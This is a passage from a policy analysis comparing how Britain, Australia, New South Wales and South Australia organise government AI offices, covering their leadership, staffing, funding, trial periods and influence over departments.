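Hannah White, chief executive of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, welcomed the OPMC as "long overdue". The institute's commission had recommended something like it in 2024. But Dunlop, in the institute's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up of the technology department a mistake. These views are compatible, since a government can strengthen its centre without abolishing a line department.

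Dunlop objected mainly that the old department could consider AI together with other new technologies, digital infrastructure and the government's own computer systems, whereas now three departments, each with a wider brief, would have to work out who did what. She also said reorganising can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new IT, changes to pay and lost work are included.

A member of the House of Lords objected to the delay almost immediately, warning that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*. A digital policy consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that supporters thought the new structure could eventually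 produce a more coordinated approach. Critics and supporters could both be right, because the disruption of moving people comes first and any improvement in coordination takes longer.

The history of Britain's Government Digital Service, set up in 2011, is the best available evidence on whether a position at the centre of government helps. Ball writes that the service had considerable early success because the Cabinet Office was strong enough to make reluctant departments cooperate. Dunlop counters that the service struggled to deliver digital transformation from the Cabinet Office. The central position probably gave the service influence while senior ministers were willing to back it, and helped much less once they were not.

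A parliamentary committee had also examined the service's 2024 move to the technology department. It concluded that the Cabinet Office should have housed the government's digital centre, but that recommending a reversal at that stage in the parliament would be unrealistic. It also found that delays from the move had held up the government's digital plans. After Burnham's announcement, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that splitting the technology department could fragment its work and overload the departments taking it on (Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

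Albanese avoided most of these problems. He added a small unit to his department and left the industry department in place, so hardly anyone had to change jobs or report to a new minister. But Hanson has to rely on officials who answer to someone else for much of the expertise he needs.

### New South Wales's Office for AI

New South Wales announced its Office for AI in early September 2025, more than a year after a state review recommended it. It is part of Digital NSW, within the Department of Customer Service. Laura Christie, the department's chief information and digital officer, oversees it. iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI* describes the office's job as leading a coordinated rollout of AI across the state public service. The office writes operational policy, helps agencies build their skills and puts the state's AI Assessment Framework into practice.

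The first director of the NSW Office for AI is Daniel Roelink, who previously ran digital strategy, investment and architecture at Digital NSW. The state was looking for 13 more people to join him, according to iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director*. Jihad Dib, the responsible minister, said the money would come from "existing resources", and a spokesperson confirmed that this meant Digital NSW's budget. Digital NSW promoted Roelink from within and then had to fill his old job, as also happened with Peter Good's move to the federal Office.

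The state gave the office an initial two-year trial, which should end around September 2027. A time limit forces someone to ask whether the office has been useful. However, an agency that dislikes the office's advice can wait to see whether the office survives, and good candidates may hesitate to apply for a job that could disappear.

The office advises agencies but does not deploy AI for them. It also supports the AI Review Committee, a group of mostly outside experts who assess high-risk projects. If a hospital wanted software to decide which patients a specialist should see first, the office could help its managers apply the framework, and the committee would assess the project if it counted as high-risk. The hospital would remain responsible for the software. Having to explain a project to outside experts gives managers a good reason to prepare properly, although iTnews does not report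 that the office or the committee can stop a project.

This work has little to do with data centres. Planning officials and the state's energy minister, not Roelink's team, would decide on a site in western Sydney. Hanson's staff would need to deal with them too, because working only with the state's AI office would do little for the AI standards.

### South Australia's Office for AI

South Australia's office has a similar purpose but apparently more money. The South Australian Government said its director, Peter Meere, would lead the "strategic and responsible adoption of AI" across the public service. Meere had led the state education department's policy on AI in schools and had earlier worked in the Prime Minister's department in Canberra. In its announcement, the government did not say how many people the office would employ or which department would host it.

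When Meere started in October 2025, Michael Brown, assistant minister to the Premier for AI and the digital economy, spoke for the office. That gave the office a political connection to the Premier, although the Premier was not necessarily involved in its work.

The 2025–26 state budget committed $28 million for "the creation of the Office for AI", according to InDaily's *Top public servant to lead SA's office for AI* (2025). The money probably covers more than the office itself. In the same article, Brown referred to a "program" that would let health workers spend more time with patients and police officers spend less time on paperwork. He said the office would help agencies develop "proof of value" projects, small trials that test whether an AI tool is worth buying or expanding.

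A rough calculation also suggests that South Australia's $28 million covers more than salaries. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, a team of 14, the size New South Wales was planning, would cost $2.8 million a year, or about $11 million over four years. Either South Australia planned a much larger team, or much of the money was for trials, software and other work with agencies. InDaily did not report how many years the money covers, so any annual figure would be a guess.

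Meere's influence also depends on who controls the money. If he decides which trials to fund, a department that wants one has to follow his rules on safety and reporting. If the money goes straight to departments, he has to rely mostly on them finding his advice useful.

### Which differences matter most

The table compares the four offices. The state entries describe the plans in 2025, and the staffing in particular may have changed since.

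| | Federal Office of AI | Britain's AI Taskforce | New South Wales | South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it sits** | Prime Minister's department | OPMC | Digital NSW | Unclear |
| **Who leads it** | Fergus Hanson | Ollie Ilott, with Patrick Vallance as chair | Daniel Roelink | Peter Meere |
| **Staff** | Two senior officials known; total not public | Not public | A director and 13 further staff sought | Not public |
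| **Money** | Not public | Not public | Digital NSW's existing budget | $28 million, probably including trials |
| **Main job** | The AI standards and ministers' AI work | National AI strategy and public sector adoption | State agencies' use of AI | State agencies' use of AI |
| **Main means of influence** | Advice to the Prime Minister; work on a bill | Advice to the Prime Minister; an AI minister who attends Cabinet | Policy, assessment rules and support for expert reviews | Help with trials, possibly with funding |
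| **End date** | None announced | None announced | Two-year trial | None announced |

None of the four appears to have the power to give departments orders, so the support of the head of government probably matters most when departments disagree. Hanson and Ilott both work close to a Prime Minister who has made AI a priority. Roelink works inside one line department and would probably find it harder to persuade an equally senior official in another. He may not often need to, because advising a hospital on software rarely requires one minister to give way to another.

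Britain's clearest advantage is that it has ministers whose job is to give AI regular attention. Narayan can raise a dispute in Cabinet, and Burnham's committee can settle it without waiting for a place on the full Cabinet's agenda. Albanese does not appear to have announced a similar committee. He could set one up without legislation, and it would probably help the Office more than a few extra staff, since officials can spend months on a disagreement that only ministers can resolve.

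The planned bill gives the Australian Office an advantage of its own. Departments can discuss a national strategy for years while each continues with its own projects, but they have to agree on one definition of a large data centre and on who pays creators before the bill reaches Parliament. This gives Hanson a deadline that Ilott seems to lack, at least until the bill passes.

Technical knowledge is the next most important factor in settling disputes, because an official who can explain what a model did in testing is harder to dismiss than one who can only ask departments to cooperate. Britain has put its testers beside its strategists, while Australia would need good working relations between the Office and the AI Safety Institute to get the same result. Staff numbers and budgets matter less, although a very small team will have to ignore some disputes.

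Copying the British model would not solve the Office's problem with the states. British ministers can take over a planning decision in England if they think it is important enough, but Albanese can't do that in Queensland. A larger Office with its own minister and Cabinet committee would still have had to negotiate with David Crisafulli over coal and gas.
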